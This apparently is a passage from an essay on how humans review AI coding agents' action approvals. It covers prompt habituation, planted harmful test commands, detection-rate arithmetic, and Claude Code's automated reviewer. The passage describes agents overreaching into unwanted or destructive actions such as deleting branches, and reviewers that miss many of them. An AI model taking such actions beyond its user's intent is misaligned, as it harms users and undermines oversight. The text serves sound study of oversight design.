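Because people habituate to repeated prompts, dangerous requests probably should not look like routine ones or be approved with the same keystroke. For example, a tool could require the user to type a branch's name before the agent deletes it. This would at least prevent the kind of accidental keypress that Fleck and Mitroff observed in visual search.

Some login systems use a similar method called number matching. The login screen displays a number, and the user has to type it into a phone app. A person who receives a request for a login they didn't start has no number to type, so they can't approve it by reflex. The method would give less protection with an agent because the user, who started the session, would always have the number in front of them, whether or not the agent had done more than it should. Typing the branch's name is more useful because it directs the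 user's attention to what the agent is about to delete.

#### Limits on load

Breaks, rotation and shared shifts are meant to keep people from reviewing while tired. But in the planted-command test, testers refused only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so an employer would also have to reduce the pressure to approve. The paper recommends that reviewers not be the people who benefit from quick approval, but a developer working alone with an agent is always in that position.

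#### Planted tests

An employer can measure reviewers' attention by planting known harmful requests among the real ones. Anthropic's test did this safely by changing only the text on the screen. Airport software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The paper suggests that a reviewer who misses a planted request could be given a break, a change of task or retraining.

Planted tests may also improve detection by making requests that should be refused less rare. The earlier reviewer of 1,000 requests has a *d'* of 2 and treats a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. If an employer adds 10 planted requests and the reviewer cares as much about missing a test as about missing a real harmful request, the best cut-off falls from 0.69 to 0.14. The reviewer then catches 80% of the harmful requests instead of 62%, but refuses 126 harmless ones instead of 45. Real people would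 probably change less than this, as the radiologists in the mammography study did.

After only 10 tests, someone who missed 4 could have a true miss rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%, so the results are more useful for judging a whole team or a new design than for judging one person. Using them this way also reduces the risk, which the paper acknowledges, that employers will use the data to monitor and rank their staff.

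Testers can easily plant a command that would wipe a disk, but overreach is much harder to plant because the same deletion can be right for one user and wrong for another. A team could therefore pass every planted test and still approve actions that nobody wanted.

### What a person adds to an automated reviewer

One objection to automated review is that it removes an independent judgment. In Claude Code, the same company makes the agent and its reviewer, so both models may fail to recognise the same danger. A fault in the reviewer affects every user at once, whereas one developer's lapse usually affects one project. A model also has to infer what the user meant, and it can get this badly wrong. When Ji and colleagues tested the automated reviewer with vague instructions, it blocked only 30% of the unauthorised actions it received.

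Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

The reply is that few people review that way. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with nearly all approval requests turned off, and that 62% of users had used that mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a command. Weak approvals can also do damage later if companies train agents on them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that a tired user's "yes" would then teach the agent that the action was acceptable.

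In the planted-command test, using the testers' refusals as a second check after auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and testers refused 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked.

But this test gave people little chance to use what they know best, which is the user's purpose. The planted commands were dangerous whatever the task, so recognising them only took attention. In Yan's experiment, the actions were ordinary and people had to judge whether they fitted the task. They refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond it. The case for keeping a person as approver rests on requests like these, but nobody has yet compared a person and a model on the same requests in real work.

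A compromise would send the user only the doubtful cases, such as actions that Claude Code's quick check flags and its slow check clears. On Anthropic's error rates, the user would see about 81 of the 1,000 requests. On average, half a request among those 81 would be harmful, or 0.6%, so harm would be almost as rare as before. If users caught 60% of the harmful actions they saw, the share of all harmful actions caught would rise from 83% to 89%. If they caught 14%, it would rise to about 84%. The estimate is rough because the difference between the two checks comes from about five actions.

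Users can instead choose which actions to review by their consequences. In auto mode, an ask rule still forces an approval request, so a developer could require one before any change to a production system and leave the rest to the model. They would see few requests, all about actions they had already decided were worth reviewing. Occasional planted tests would show whether the developer still reads the requests.
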